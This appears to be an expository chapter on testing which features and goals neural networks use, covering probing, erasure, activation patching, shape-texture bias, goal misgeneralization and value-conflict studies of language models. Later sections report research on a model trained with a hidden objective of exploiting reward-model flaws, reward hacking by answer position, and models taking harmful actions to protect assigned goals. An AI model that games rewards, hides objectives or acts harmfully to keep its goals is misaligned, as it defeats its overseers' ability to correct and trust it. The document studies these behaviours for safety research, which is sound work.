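In the two-number network, a probe that reads only b has w = (0, 1), so removing its direction changes (a, b) to (a, 0) and leaves the answers the same. In a real network, a second probe can often recover the property from what is left. Elazar and colleagues therefore train another probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value. They then pass the altered activations through the rest of the model.

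The method needs a control because removing any information might harm the model. Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions and compared the damage. They applied the method to BERT's last hidden layer, which the model uses to predict words. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after erasure |
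|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word's grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 12% | 7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% | 585 | 56% | 12% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% | 264 | 90% | 62% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 93% | 83% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

The evidence of use is clearest for broad parts of speech. Erasing them lowered performance by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by about 4. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing this information did not lower performance. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much performance fell after erasure, though six properties are too few to establish a general rule.

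Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but the evidence is weak. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30. Removing 738 random directions causes a drop of 82 points, compared with 87 for the probe's directions. Even for the other properties, random directions are an imperfect control, because the probe's directions may carry more of the variation in the activations. A stricter control would change the activations by the same distance as removing the probe's directions does.

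A second control checks whether erasure removed more than the intended property. The researchers gave the model the correct value of the erased property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for broad parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also destroyed other useful information. Retraining alone can raise accuracy by 3 or 4 points, which explains how 97% exceeds the original 94%.

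The result also depends on the input. In the test above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in most of BERT's original training, accuracy before removal was about 58%. Erasing the feature that marks the start of a phrase then lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for erasing random directions. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model may ignore a feature on one kind of input and use it on another. An experimenter should therefore erase shape from the red-circle classifier on conflict items, agreement items and gray objects separately. If the classifier uses shape only when color is absent, erasing shape will change its answers only on the gray objects.

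### Replacing a feature's value

Erasing a feature can leave activations that the network never produces on its own. In the two-number network, b is always +1 or −1, and erasure sets it to 0. Activation patching instead replaces the value with one from another input.

The experimenter starts with two images that differ only in shape, such as a red square and a red circle. The red circle goes through the network first, and the experimenter saves its activations at one layer. The red square goes through next, but at the same layer its shape value is replaced with the one from the circle. If w is the direction that encodes shape, the new activations are

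h′ = h_square + [(w·h_circle − w·h_square)/(w·w)] w.

The network then computes its answer from h′. In the earlier example of output probabilities, the log-odds of label 1 were +1 for red squares and +5 for red circles. If the replacement raises the red square's log-odds from +1 to +4, it produces (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 75%, of the effect of changing the shape in the image itself. If the circle and the square have nearly the same log-odds, the experimenter should report the raw change, because dividing by a number near zero makes the percentage meaningless.

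As a control, the experimenter can take the replacement from another red square. Since the shape hasn't changed, the answer should stay about the same. Replacing every activation in a layer is much less informative, because if all later computation depends on that layer, the network must give the circle's answer whichever part of the layer mattered.

### How erasure and replacement can mislead

A network may encode the same feature more than once. Suppose it stores shape in two activations, b₁ and b₂, and answers 1 when their sum is positive. For a circle, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. Setting b₁ to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so the answer doesn't change, even though the answer depends entirely on shape. Measuring the log-odds would reveal this dependence, and so would setting both activations to 0. In the aircraft study mentioned earlier, suppressing any one of eight units never changed the predicted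 class. The units may be irrelevant, or other units may have compensated for the suppressed one.

Repeated erasure removes extra copies of a feature that a linear probe can find in the same layer, but not a nonlinear copy, such as the one in u and v. In that case the first linear probe scores at chance, so the procedure stops without removing anything, and a later layer can still use shape. Erasure also can't undo what the network has already done with a feature. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which would explain why erasing them from the last layer did no harm. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test at several layers.

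Another feature may hide the effect of erasing the one being tested. Dejl and colleagues give the example of a network unit whose two inputs cancel. Removing the first input has no effect while the second is present, but once the second is gone, removing the first lowers the output from 0.9 to 0. Erasing shape may likewise have no effect while color is present, so the experimenter should erase the two features separately and then together. Such cases may be common. Dejl and colleagues estimate that methods based on slight changes overlook conflicts involving, on average, 49% of the units in the simple networks they studied.

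A badly chosen direction can cause the opposite error, in which erasing a feature appears to have an effect even though the network doesn't use that feature. Suppose the experimenter trained the probe on red circles and blue squares, and it weighted a and b equally, so that w = (1, 1). Removing this direction changes the activations of a red circle from (1, 1) to (0, 0). The output layer, which reads only a, now receives 0, and the experimenter may conclude that the network needed shape. For a red square, w·h = 1 − 1 = 0, so the same erasure changes nothing. An effect on agreement items but not on conflict items therefore suggests that the direction mixes color and shape.

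Replacement can also change the output by activating a unit that is normally inactive. Suppose a layer has two units: b, which encodes shape but isn't used by later layers, and d, which later layers do use but which is 0 for every ordinary image. A probe with w = (1, 1) recovers shape perfectly because b + d equals b on these images. If an experimenter replaces a square's value along w with a circle's, (b, d) changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because d is no longer 0, even though the network doesn't use b and d doesn't vary with shape in ordinary images.

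To avoid this error, the experimenter can subtract the average activations for squares from those for circles, with color balanced. In this example the difference is (2, 0), which has no component along d, and moving the activations along (2, 0) doesn't change the output. It also helps to check whether the altered activations resemble any that the network produces for real images. The error in this example comes from choosing the wrong direction, which can happen even when the probe scores perfectly.

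### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced Deep Feature Reweighting, the repair method mentioned earlier. Like Tsoy and Konstantinov's test, it retrains the last layer on a small dataset in which the misleading cue and the intended feature vary independently.

The table shows accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of cue and label where the network is least accurate. In training, the misleading cue usually agreed with the label in the first four tasks and always agreed with it in the colored digits task.

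| Task and misleading cue | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of bird; background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Hair color; gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Relation between two sentences; negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comments; mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |
| Digits in five classes; color | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The colored-digit experiment is the closest to the red-circle test. The network relied on color so completely that it got none of the worst group right, but its activations contained enough information about the digits for a new last layer to reach 77.3%. A network trained without any link between color and digit reached 94.5%.

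If a new last layer learns to predict a feature, the feature was available in the activations below it, but the original network may not have used it. In the two-number example, the original output layer has weights of 1 for a and 0 for b, so it ignores shape. A new output layer trained on shape learns weights of 0 and 1 and classifies shape perfectly.

Success also does not show that the ambiguous training taught the network the feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a 0 or a 1 in the top half and a 7 or a 9 in the bottom half. They trained one network on the top digit alone, then gave it a new last layer for the bottom digit, which reached 92.5% accuracy. A network trained on images where both digits always indicated the same class reached 99%. Most of that accuracy could therefore have come from general features that are useful for any digit. When the bottom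 half showed a car or a truck instead, training on the top digit alone led to only 61.4% accuracy. Ambiguous training did no better, so there is little sign that it taught the network to tell cars from trucks.

Pretraining provided much of the information for the bird task. A new last layer reached 88.7% accuracy on the worst group when added to a network trained only on ImageNet. One added to a network trained on the birds from random weights reached only 53.9%.

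Another test in the same study gives more direct evidence that the original network used both features. Kirichenko and colleagues showed the network the bird alone, the background alone and the complete image. Its score for a label on the complete image, before conversion to a probability, was close to the sum of its scores on the two parts. The decision model's weighted sum behaves the same way. This suggests that the bird affected the original network's output even when the background determined the answer.

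Changing the last layer didn't always change the preference much. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on images with misleading textures raised the shape ratio from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. The new last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76% to 65%. These results are consistent with Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that the lower layers largely determine which cue a network follows.

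In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied last-layer retraining further, including on medical data. They conclude that it can raise accuracy on the worst-performing group but that the model remains susceptible to misleading cues. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the new last layer uses only the intended feature, and the experimenter should repeat the conflict test after retraining.

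### Shape in networks that follow texture

Shape in the shape-texture images is a well-studied example of a feature that networks encode but seldom follow when the cues conflict. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained linear probes on the activations of two networks trained on ImageNet. One set of probes identified the shape in each conflict image and the other the texture, with 16 categories each, so chance is about 6%. The table compares the probes on the last convolutional layer with the networks' own answers.

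| Network | Network's answer matches shape | Network's answer matches texture | Probe for shape | Probe for texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19% | 32% | 78% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | 16% | 41% | 66% | 81% |

AlexNet classified images by texture more often than by shape, but shape was easier to decode than texture. Even in ResNet-50, a probe could identify the shape in two-thirds of the images. Both networks encoded far more about shape than could be seen from their answers.

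The table makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. The probes trained on conflict images, which the networks had never seen, and this helped them with texture too. For ResNet-50, the probe beat the network's own answers by 50 points on shape and 40 on texture. The reported accuracies are also slightly too high because they are the best the probes reached during training. The images reuse 160 photographs for their shapes, so a probe that has seen a photograph in one texture could recognize its outline in another. Keeping all versions of each photograph together in either the training or the test set would prevent this when repeating the test.

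Shape became harder to decode in the layers closest to the output, so the networks seem to discard some of this information before producing an output. Shape could still affect the output, but the experiment didn't test whether it does.

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed a network pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and measured how strongly each unit's responses to the two images were correlated. They did the same for pairs with the same texture but different shapes. From these correlations, they estimated that 349 of the 2,048 units in a ResNet-50's last stage encoded shape and 692 encoded texture. In a network trained on images with misleading textures, the estimates were 536 for shape and 477 for texture.

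These figures are better for comparing networks than for counting units. The same method assigned 276 shape units to a network that processes only patches 9 pixels wide, which are too small to show the outline of most objects. The formula gives every category a positive share, so even a network with no information about shape would get some shape units. The ordinary ResNet-50 had only 73 more shape units than the patch network. The increase to 536 is stronger evidence that training can change how much of a network responds to shape.

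Neither a high probe score nor a large number of shape units shows that the output depends on the encoded shape information. Jiang and colleagues cite both studies for the more limited conclusion that a network may encode shape in its intermediate layers even when texture determines its answer.

### Changing the cue without changing the weights

The cue a network follows can depend on how it is tested. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, adapted the shape-texture test to resemble the tests psychologists give to children. With the new images and procedure, a wide range of pretrained networks showed a shape bias. The texture bias found with the standard test is therefore not a fixed property of these networks. Because both the images and the procedure changed, the overall result doesn't show how much each contributed.

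With a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, an experimenter can change the prompt and keep the images the same. Suppose the model is given 1,000 shape-texture images with the question "What is in this picture?" and names the shape in 300 and the texture in 500. When asked instead to identify each object by its outline, it names the shape in 600. The weights haven't changed, so the model must have been able to recognize the shape in at least 300 images where it first gave another answer.

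If a model answers by shape when told to use the outline, that doesn't show that shape affected its original answers. The instruction changes which answer is correct, so it tests whether the model can use shape, much as a control run does, but without training. To study preference, the experimenter should compare several prompts that mention neither shape nor texture. If the score varies widely between "What is this?" and "Name the object", the experimenter should report the prompt with each score instead of saying that the model prefers texture.

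As in other conflict tests, the experimenter should report shape and texture answers separately, because a prompt can raise the shape ratio just by reducing texture answers. Images whose shape and texture agree help to detect a prompt that merely makes the model less accurate. If a prompt has no effect, the model may still encode shape but fail to interpret the instruction or connect it to the image.

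### Combining the three results

The table describes shape in the red-circle classifier. Shape is "decodable" if a probe clearly beats its controls on images where color and shape vary independently. It "changes output" if erasing or replacing the encoded shape affects the output more than the control changes do. It is "followed" if the classifier gives the shape answer in most conflicts between color and shape.

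| Decodable | Changes output | Followed | What one can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The classifier encodes and uses shape, and shape usually outweighs color in these conflicts. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The classifier uses shape, but shape doesn't usually outweigh the other influences on its answers. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The test probably missed a second encoding or an earlier use of shape, or a third feature produces the shape answers. |
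| Yes | No | No | The classifier encodes shape, but there is no evidence that it uses this encoding on the images tested. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The classifier probably uses shape in a form that the probe can't read. |
| No | Yes | No | The classifier may use shape in a form that the probe can't read, or the change may have had a side effect. |
| No | No | Yes | Both internal tests missed what determines the answers, which may be shape or a third feature. |
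| No | No | No | There is no evidence that the classifier encodes or uses shape at the layers tested. A control run can show whether it could have learned to. |

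## Judging what the result says about goals and values

Some writers on AI safety use conflict tests on images as evidence about the goals of advanced AI systems. They start from a network like the red-circle classifier. Color and shape fit the training data equally well, but training repeatedly produces networks that classify by color, because color is easier to learn. The rewards developers use to train an AI agent may also fit two goals equally well, such as helping people and winning their approval. If ease of learning determines which goal is learned, as it does with features, the agent will learn the easier goal, whether or not the developers intended it.

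### A dispute over shape and texture

In an online debate about this argument, one participant held that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, consistently finds the color detector because it is simpler. A critic replied that the training data matter more. Image networks usually train on small random crops of photographs, which often cut off an animal's outline but keep its fur, so only texture reliably matches the label. The critic added that a vision system modeled on that of primates also followed texture, and that networks trained on more natural crops learn to use shape. The first participant answered that explaining the outcome requires both the data and the inductive biases. People and networks probably share a bias toward simple solutions, but that bias doesn't favor the goals people want.

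Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's study of texture bias supports the critic's point about crops. Networks trained with less severe cropping and with blur, noise and color changes classified most conflict images by shape. Kayyam (2026) argues instead, in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, that texture bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data or altered images won't remove it. Researchers still disagree about the cause in images. If how an experimenter crops photographs can change the outcome, knowing which cue is simpler isn't enough to predict which one a network will follow.

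Simplicity is also harder to define for goals than for image cues. Scimeca and colleagues could rank image cues by how large a network had to be to memorize them. No established measure ranks goals such as helping people or winning their approval in this way, so whichever goal a model ends up with, anyone can say afterward that it was the simpler one.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally states a weaker version of the argument. It defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if the same behavior is optimal for both in every training situation. Training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the unintended objective in new situations. This shows that the failure can happen, but not how often or which objective training will favor.

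### Agents that skillfully pursue the wrong thing

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) extended the design from classifiers to agents that play video games. In one game, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin at the far end of each level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies. They also ran the maze test of a yellow gem against a red line, where the agents' apparent preference for yellow came partly from the color channel they had learned to use.

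In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues collected more examples and stressed that the reward in such cases can be correct. In one, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the partner visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected penalties. In another, a language model had seen examples of asking for missing numbers before solving an arithmetic problem. It asked a question even when no number was missing.

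*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to choose by position, which also affected its answers to questions from outside the training data. The paper treats this as goal misgeneralization. But answering A every time takes no skill, so the result is also an example of the constant answer that the four-cell table was designed to detect.

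If a model still acts skillfully, confusion can be ruled out as the explanation for its behavior. If the coin agent had fallen into pits, its failure to collect the coin would have shown only that it couldn't handle the new levels. But an agent that crosses a whole level safely and ignores the coin is evidently still capable, so its behavior is evidence about what it pursues.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* checks whether agents that miss the intended goal can still navigate, using mazes where the cheese is usually in a corner. All the agents did well when the cheese was in its usual place. When it was elsewhere, agents that scored lower on reaching the cheese scored higher on reaching the corner, although training never used the corner score. The agents that missed the cheese could therefore still navigate well enough to reach the corner.

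An average can misrepresent skill as well as preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that an agent could solve more than half of its mazes perfectly, get stuck in the rest, and have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4. They rarely saw this, but an experimenter who reports only the mean could think such an agent incapable.

### Cheese or corner

A capable agent may also pursue different things in different places. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right of its mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right corner. It was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was nearby.

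Three descriptions fit this behavior. The agent may add up two influences, with the cheese's influence weakening with distance. It may follow a context-dependent rule, such as "go to the cheese if it is close, otherwise go to the corner". Or it may have two goals that become active in different situations.

Plotting choices against distance helps separate the first two. Suppose an agent's log-odds of choosing the cheese are 2 − 0.5d, where d is the distance in squares. It then chooses the cheese 73% of the time at 2 squares and 27% of the time at 6. An agent that goes to the cheese only within 4 squares would choose it every time at 2 squares and never at 6. Both agents average 50% over equal numbers of mazes at the two distances, but a plot covering the distances in between would show the first agent's rate falling gradually and the second's dropping abruptly after 4 squares.

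An agent that weighs the cheese against the effort of reaching it should respond to path length. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for path length, so the agent was partly responding to how close the cheese looked.

It is hard to tell a context-dependent rule from two goals by choices alone, because either can produce any pattern of choices over distance. Mini and colleagues therefore looked inside the network and found 11 channels, or sets of activations, that tracked the cheese. By changing these activations, they could partly redirect the agent to other squares. This result fits their description of several context-dependent goals better than it fits a single fixed rule, but it doesn't settle whether a pull toward a visible object should be called a goal.

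### How goals differ from features

The experimenter chose both candidates in these tests, as in the test of color against shape. But the coin agent's run to the end of the level also fits other goals, such as moving right or reaching the final wall. A level that ends on the left would distinguish the goal of reaching the end from the goal of moving right, and each further candidate needs its own test. This is the same problem as the third feature, but there are more candidates because goals can concern anything an agent might bring about.

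A goal also concerns outcomes across many situations, while color is a property of a single image. An agent whose goal is to reach the end of the level should find another route when a wall blocks the usual one, even if that means going left. An agent with a habit of moving right will stay at the wall. The red-circle classifier has no routes to choose between, so a color score of 100% can't show this kind of persistence.

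Language models have also learned a great deal before their later training begins. A classifier with random initial weights must learn to detect color, and may stop learning once it can. A pretrained model has already learned about honesty, approval and many other values, and further training may only change which of them it acts on. In the experiments by Warstadt and colleagues, models with more pretraining relied less on surface features and more on grammatical ones. Pretraining could likewise make an intended goal easier to learn, or an unintended one.

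Finally, a language model may treat an elaborate moral dilemma as a test and answer accordingly, whereas a red square gives a classifier no sign that it is being tested. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) offers a partial check by presenting the same conflict in formats that range from a few lines of text to a simulated mailbox. If a model refuses the harmful action in a short question but takes it in the mailbox, no single score describes its behavior in both. The difference wouldn't prove that the model recognized the short question as a test, because the mailbox also adds details and tools.

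### Value conflicts in language models

Suppose a language model chooses the honest action in 50% of dilemmas that set honesty against kindness. It may have both values and follow whichever is stronger in each dilemma. Its choices may instead depend on wording, or it may have no stable value on the subject. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Same prompt again | Reworded prompt or reordered options | Stronger reasons for honesty |
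|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of values | Same answer | Same answer | More honest choices |
| Sensitivity to wording | Same answer | Answer often changes | More honest choices on average, with reversals |
| No stable value | Answer may change | Answer often changes | No consistent effect |

Reordering the options is the easiest check. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies it to 30 models that choose between short-term and long-term options. When each type of option comes first half the time, a model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50%.

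*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 value conflicts about risky behavior such as deception and power-seeking. In one, an AI system learns that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt clinical trials that are helping dying patients. A language model labeled the values behind each action, using 16 categories such as Truthfulness, Privacy and Care. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action. Chiu and colleagues used these wins to rank the values with the Elo system, which rates chess players by whom they beat.

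In their choices, the leading models all ranked Privacy first or second. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked Care in their top three, while GPT-4.1 ranked it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11th. When Chiu and colleagues asked the models directly which values mattered more, the answers didn't match the choices. For both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, Privacy came 14th in the answers and first in the choices. The rank correlations between stated and chosen values were −0.32 for Claude and −0.12 for GPT-4o. With only 16 values, neither correlation is reliably different from zero, so the two rankings look unrelated rather than opposed.

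The value rankings inferred from models' choices were fairly consistent across settings such as healthcare and education, which counts against the idea that these models have no stable tendencies. But the design doesn't show that Privacy itself causes the choices. Each action supports several values at once, and the action that protects privacy may often be the more cautious or more clearly legal one. A model that always took the cautious action would then seem to value privacy highly. Researchers could test this by writing pairs of dilemmas in which the action that protects privacy is cautious in one and drastic in the other. Chiu and colleagues also report that their value rankings predict risky behavior on HarmBench, a separate safety test. This is useful evidence that the rankings can serve as a warning sign, though a general tendency toward caution could also explain the result.

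### Letting the model decline to choose

A forced choice can make a weak tendency look like a firm one. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reran AIRiskDilemmas on 24 models and let them answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference". When asked about values in the abstract, models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Dropping the neutral answers made the stated ranking match forced choices in the dilemmas more closely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

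When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlations for many models fell to zero or below. This doesn't mean that the models' values changed, because if a model answers "Depends" to 2,900 of the 3,000 dilemmas, its ranking of 16 values is based on only the other 100. The choice of procedure also affects claims about progress. More capable models showed a closer match between stated and chosen values under one of the three procedures (a correlation of 0.58), but not under the other two (−0.20 and −0.04).

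*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests a well-known claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favored some of the 11 countries over others, as in the original study. When the scale included a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent ranking is largely a product of the question format. But the neutral answers don't show that the ranking was random, because a small, consistent tendency could decide a forced choice even if GPT-4o picks "No preference" whenever that option is available. The evidence supports a claim about what GPT-4o does when it must choose, and counts against describing the result as a deeply held value.

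In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, five language models, including GPT-4o, rated job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for a reason before the rating significantly changed the results for three of six cultural dimensions. So did changing whether the model acted as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach. The researchers had chosen these roles because they shouldn't affect the quality of a letter.

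### Conflicts between a developer's own principles

Developers publish documents, often called model specifications, that list the principles their models should follow. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where such principles conflict. They drew 150,000 pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and used language models to write requests that force a trade-off between the values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats promising a company board that moving to the cloud will save 50%. Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it).

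More than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. Averaging over models would hide this disagreement, just as averaging over training runs can hide differences between runs. Even a single model's score of 3 may reflect either a real compromise or an answer that avoids the issue.

Of these tests, this one is most like an ambiguous training set, because a specification that doesn't establish which principle takes priority leaves the training signal ambiguous too. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of such gaps when they checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five models failed the check in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly. But the models also differ in size and training, so unclear principles may not be the cause of every disagreement. The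 three models that judged compliance also agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### Rewording the dilemma

In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) tried to separate sensitivity to wording from random variation. Eight models chose between pairs of values in five versions of each situation. They made the same choice in all five versions in 57% to 69% of situations, depending on the model. When Lee repeated identical prompts weeks later, the models gave the same answer 92% to 99% of the time. Lee concludes that the instability comes mainly from framing.

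The comparison exaggerates the difference, because five answers are less likely to all agree than two, even when they vary only by chance. If every answer has the same small probability of departing from the model's usual choice, agreement of 92% to 99% between two answers implies agreement of about 80% to 97% among five. The observed agreement among five was 57% to 69%, so the version of the situation does matter. But each model wrote its own story for each version, and a different story may give good reasons for a different choice. The working paper's result therefore doesn't measure only sensitivity to wording.

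*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used a more controlled test and found much more stability. Three models made clinical decisions while the researchers reworded only the phrases that expressed a value, such as a patient's wish for a particular treatment. The models departed from their usual decision less than 9% of the time on average, compared with 3% when the prompt was unchanged, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the phrases, the decisions changed much more often. In these cases the models responded to the content of the dilemma, as a balance of values predicts.

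A model's preferences can vary more with the deployment context than with the wording of the prompt. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares how models rank countries on various traits in different deployment contexts. Changing the context produced significant differences in 76% of country-trait combinations, and paraphrasing did so in 34%. An experimenter who tries ten paraphrases in one context may therefore greatly underestimate how much a preference varies in use.

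Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue about moral questions. After training, reordering the options reversed the model's verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%, but the model accepted the user's framing slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%).

### Strengthening one side

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made one option gradually better to see whether models chose it more often. If a model prefers saving a forest to funding a museum, it should also prefer saving a larger forest to funding that museum. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. They count a model's results on a ladder as coherent if the share of comparisons the statement wins never falls as it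 becomes more desirable.

Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sets passed on average. When the models compared two steps directly, they recognized the better one 97.3% of the time, so the failures weren't due to misunderstanding the ladders. 77% of the sets also showed a statistically significant trend across the steps. Most models therefore responded to the strength of the option, which is evidence against the complete absence of a value, but their choices often reversed between steps.

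The pass rate can overstate coherence, because a model that rejects all seven versions every time also passes, with its share of wins staying at zero. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate (80.1%), but its results were nearly flat and it showed a significant trend least often (58%). Letting the three GPT-5.4 models reason before answering raised their pass rates by 17 to 33 points but made significant trends less common. Part of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from choices that no longer respond to the steps. Reporting the pass rate only for sets in which the share of wins changes would show whether it does.

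The results also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the average pass rate was 68% for statements about life and species, and 38% for statements about personal freedom. These results don't support a general claim that a model has, or lacks, coherent values.

### An audit for a hidden objective

Conflict tests can also fail to reveal an objective that a model has. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to have such an objective. They first taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited other flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which is better evidence of a general objective than if it had exploited only the flaws it was trained to exploit.

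Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. Three found the objective, using methods that included searching the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, trying to provoke revealing behavior, and searching the training data. The team that failed had no access to the weights or the training data.

The audit shows that internal evidence can help reveal an objective that ordinary conversation doesn't. It doesn't show that internal evidence was necessary, because the successful teams also had the training data, which described the flaws at length. An objective that arose by accident wouldn't come with such documents. A unit that responds to the idea of a flawed reward model shows only that the model encodes the idea. The model's behavior on flaws it wasn't rewarded for exploiting connects that idea to its choices.

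### The case for extrapolating

The strongest reason to extrapolate from small experiments is that gradient descent trains both maze agents and language models, and in both it reinforces whatever already earns reward. If this produces regular patterns in small agents, researchers can predict the same patterns in larger models and test for them.

Brown and Young provide the best example so far. Nothing in training determined how their maze agents would choose between two unfamiliar objects, yet the choices were mostly consistent. They gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices. In 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents trained on one goal and then another kept some of their preference for the first.

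Their model of how this happens treats an object's value as the sum of its features' values. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed target and divides the increase among its features. In the simplest case, all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero. With a target of 4, training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, its value is already 2 because it is red. Training adds the missing 2 by giving 1 more to red and 1 to diamond.

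| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The second row shows the three patterns that Brown and Young found in their agents. The cross keeps its value even though it is no longer part of the goal, the repeated feature gains value, and the new feature gains less than it would have alone. The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two stages.

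Order had a smaller effect than the table suggests, since a version of the model that ignored order did almost as well. Brown and Young also used only one network design and one kind of task. Consistent scores alone don't establish that an agent has goals, because an agent that simply heads for whichever object activates its detectors most would have perfectly consistent scores.

To test whether such patterns carry over, researchers could fine-tune a mid-sized language model on conversations in which two principles always lead to the same answer. They could then use results from smaller models to predict which principle the model will follow when the two conflict. If they tested 20 pairs of principles and each prediction had a 50% chance of being right, 15 or more would be right only about 2% of the time. The predictions would also need to hold across several training runs, wordings and roles,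 and be more accurate than always naming the principle that is more common in pretraining text.

### The case against extrapolating

The strongest objection to drawing conclusions about goals from these results is that they transfer poorly even between small experiments. Color wins over shape in some image tests, but shape wins in Brown and Young's mazes. Cropping, pixel counts, input channels and the random seed have each changed which cue wins. If researchers can't predict from one maze which cue will win in another, they have little basis for predicting which of two goals an advanced system will adopt. This objection applies to predictions of a particular goal, not to the more general warning that training success doesn't determine what a system will do when two goals call for different actions.

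A second problem is that tests on language models don't yet measure the same kind of thing as the maze experiments. The maze agents had to reach an object through a series of actions. In most value tests, the model makes one choice in a written dilemma, and that choice can change with the role, the format or the presence of a neutral option. If a model chooses privacy in 3,000 dilemmas, that is evidence of how it chooses in dilemmas of that kind. To support the claim that it has a goal of protecting privacy, we would also need to see it keep protecting privacy over a long task and find another way when the first is blocked, in settings where nothing suggests a test.

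A model's behavior when two cues conflict is more useful as a reason to run more experiments on its goals and values than as a basis for specific predictions. The table lists what can be concluded from each kind of result.

| Result | What it supports | What a claim about goals or values still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier follows color in conflicts | This training setup can favor one feature when two fit | Any evidence about actions and outcomes |
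| A capable agent runs past the coin | The agent pursues something other than the coin in these levels | Tests that separate the end of the level from other candidates, and blocked routes |
| A language model favors one value in forced choices | A tendency in that format | Rewording, new roles, a neutral option and stronger reasons on each side |
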